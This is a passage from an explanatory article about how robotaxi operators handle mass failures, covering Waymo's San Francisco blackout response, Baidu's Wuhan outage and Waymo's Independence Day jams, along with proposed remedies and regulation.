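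At the hearing, Waymo said it already adjusted staffing to expected demand and had improved staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many people it had added. Missy Cummings, who led the four-drone experiment on waiting times, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman want companies to need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. A permit could require a company to show how it would handle an earthquake, which would test the whole response, not just the number of operators.

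#### Withdrawing the fleet early

Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests surged. Its representatives said the company did not cancel trips already under way because it tries to get riders to their destinations. The power company's estimates of when the lights would return were also too optimistic.

These are reasonable grounds for hesitating, because suspending a service strands people who may have no other way home. But the queue in the example grows by 20 every minute, so the longer a company waits to be certain, the more cars it has to rescue. Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which should reduce the delay. A company could also suspend service in stages, first refusing new rides while current passengers finish their trips.

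Cars withdrawn from service need somewhere to go. A car that drives back to the depot may cross several more junctions with unlit traffic signals and send a request for help at each, so parking nearby can be better. Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back in waves.

#### One decision for many vehicles

During the blackout, Waymo's operators had to confirm similar facts about San Francisco's dark signals repeatedly. Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which tells the cars there why the signals are dark, so they send fewer requests. In the worked example, a decision like this removes 70 of the 100 waiting requests at once and leaves 30 ordinary ones.

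A mistake in clearing a whole district may also affect hundreds of people, rather than just those at one junction. As with grouped events on a display, a car in an unusual situation needs to stay out of the group. The blackout instruction could cover dark signals in general and still require cars to request help at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic.

San Francisco's fire and emergency management departments want to send notices about areas to avoid directly to Waymo's software. Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing. Such a link would let the people who know where the emergency is use one message to redirect every car. The departments would have to keep the notices accurate, because a closure that nobody lifts could misdirect traffic for hours.

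The remedies work best together. Rudin and colleagues point out that several incidents at once may need different measures from each incident alone. The blackout combined failed signals, heavy traffic and a depot without power, so a company that had prepared only for failed signals might still have had nowhere to send its cars.

### Later mass stoppages

#### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some cars stopped on elevated roads and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind, although police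 reported no injuries.

Unlike in San Francisco, there is no published evidence that a backlog of requests stopped Baidu's cars. Industry sources cited by EVMagz suggested that a built-in safety response had halted them. If so, more operators would not have prevented the stoppage. They might have shortened it by reassuring passengers or guiding cars to the roadside, but only if they could still communicate with the cars. Baidu does not appear to have disclosed whether they could.

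Chinese authorities responded by suspending new permits for driverless vehicles and telling local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also affected Baidu's competitors.

#### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for the Independence Day fireworks. As the crowd left, Waymo cars blocked junctions, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). KQED (2026) reported that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show.

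Waymo blamed severe congestion, the crowds and unplanned road closures, according to The Next Web (2026). Some cars drove away when the traffic cleared, while others ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow truck. Waymo did not mention a backlog of requests in its published explanation.

Operator capacity may have played a part, but from the known facts, the cars' location seems to have mattered more. An operator cannot guide a robotaxi through a solid line of traffic or recharge its battery. Keeping cars away from the waterfront before the show ended would probably have helped more than any number of operators answering requests afterwards. The crowd was also far easier to predict than the blackout, because the date of the fireworks was known in advance.

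Mayor Daniel Lurie cited both the blackout and the fireworks in a letter to California's transportation secretary, writing that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough".
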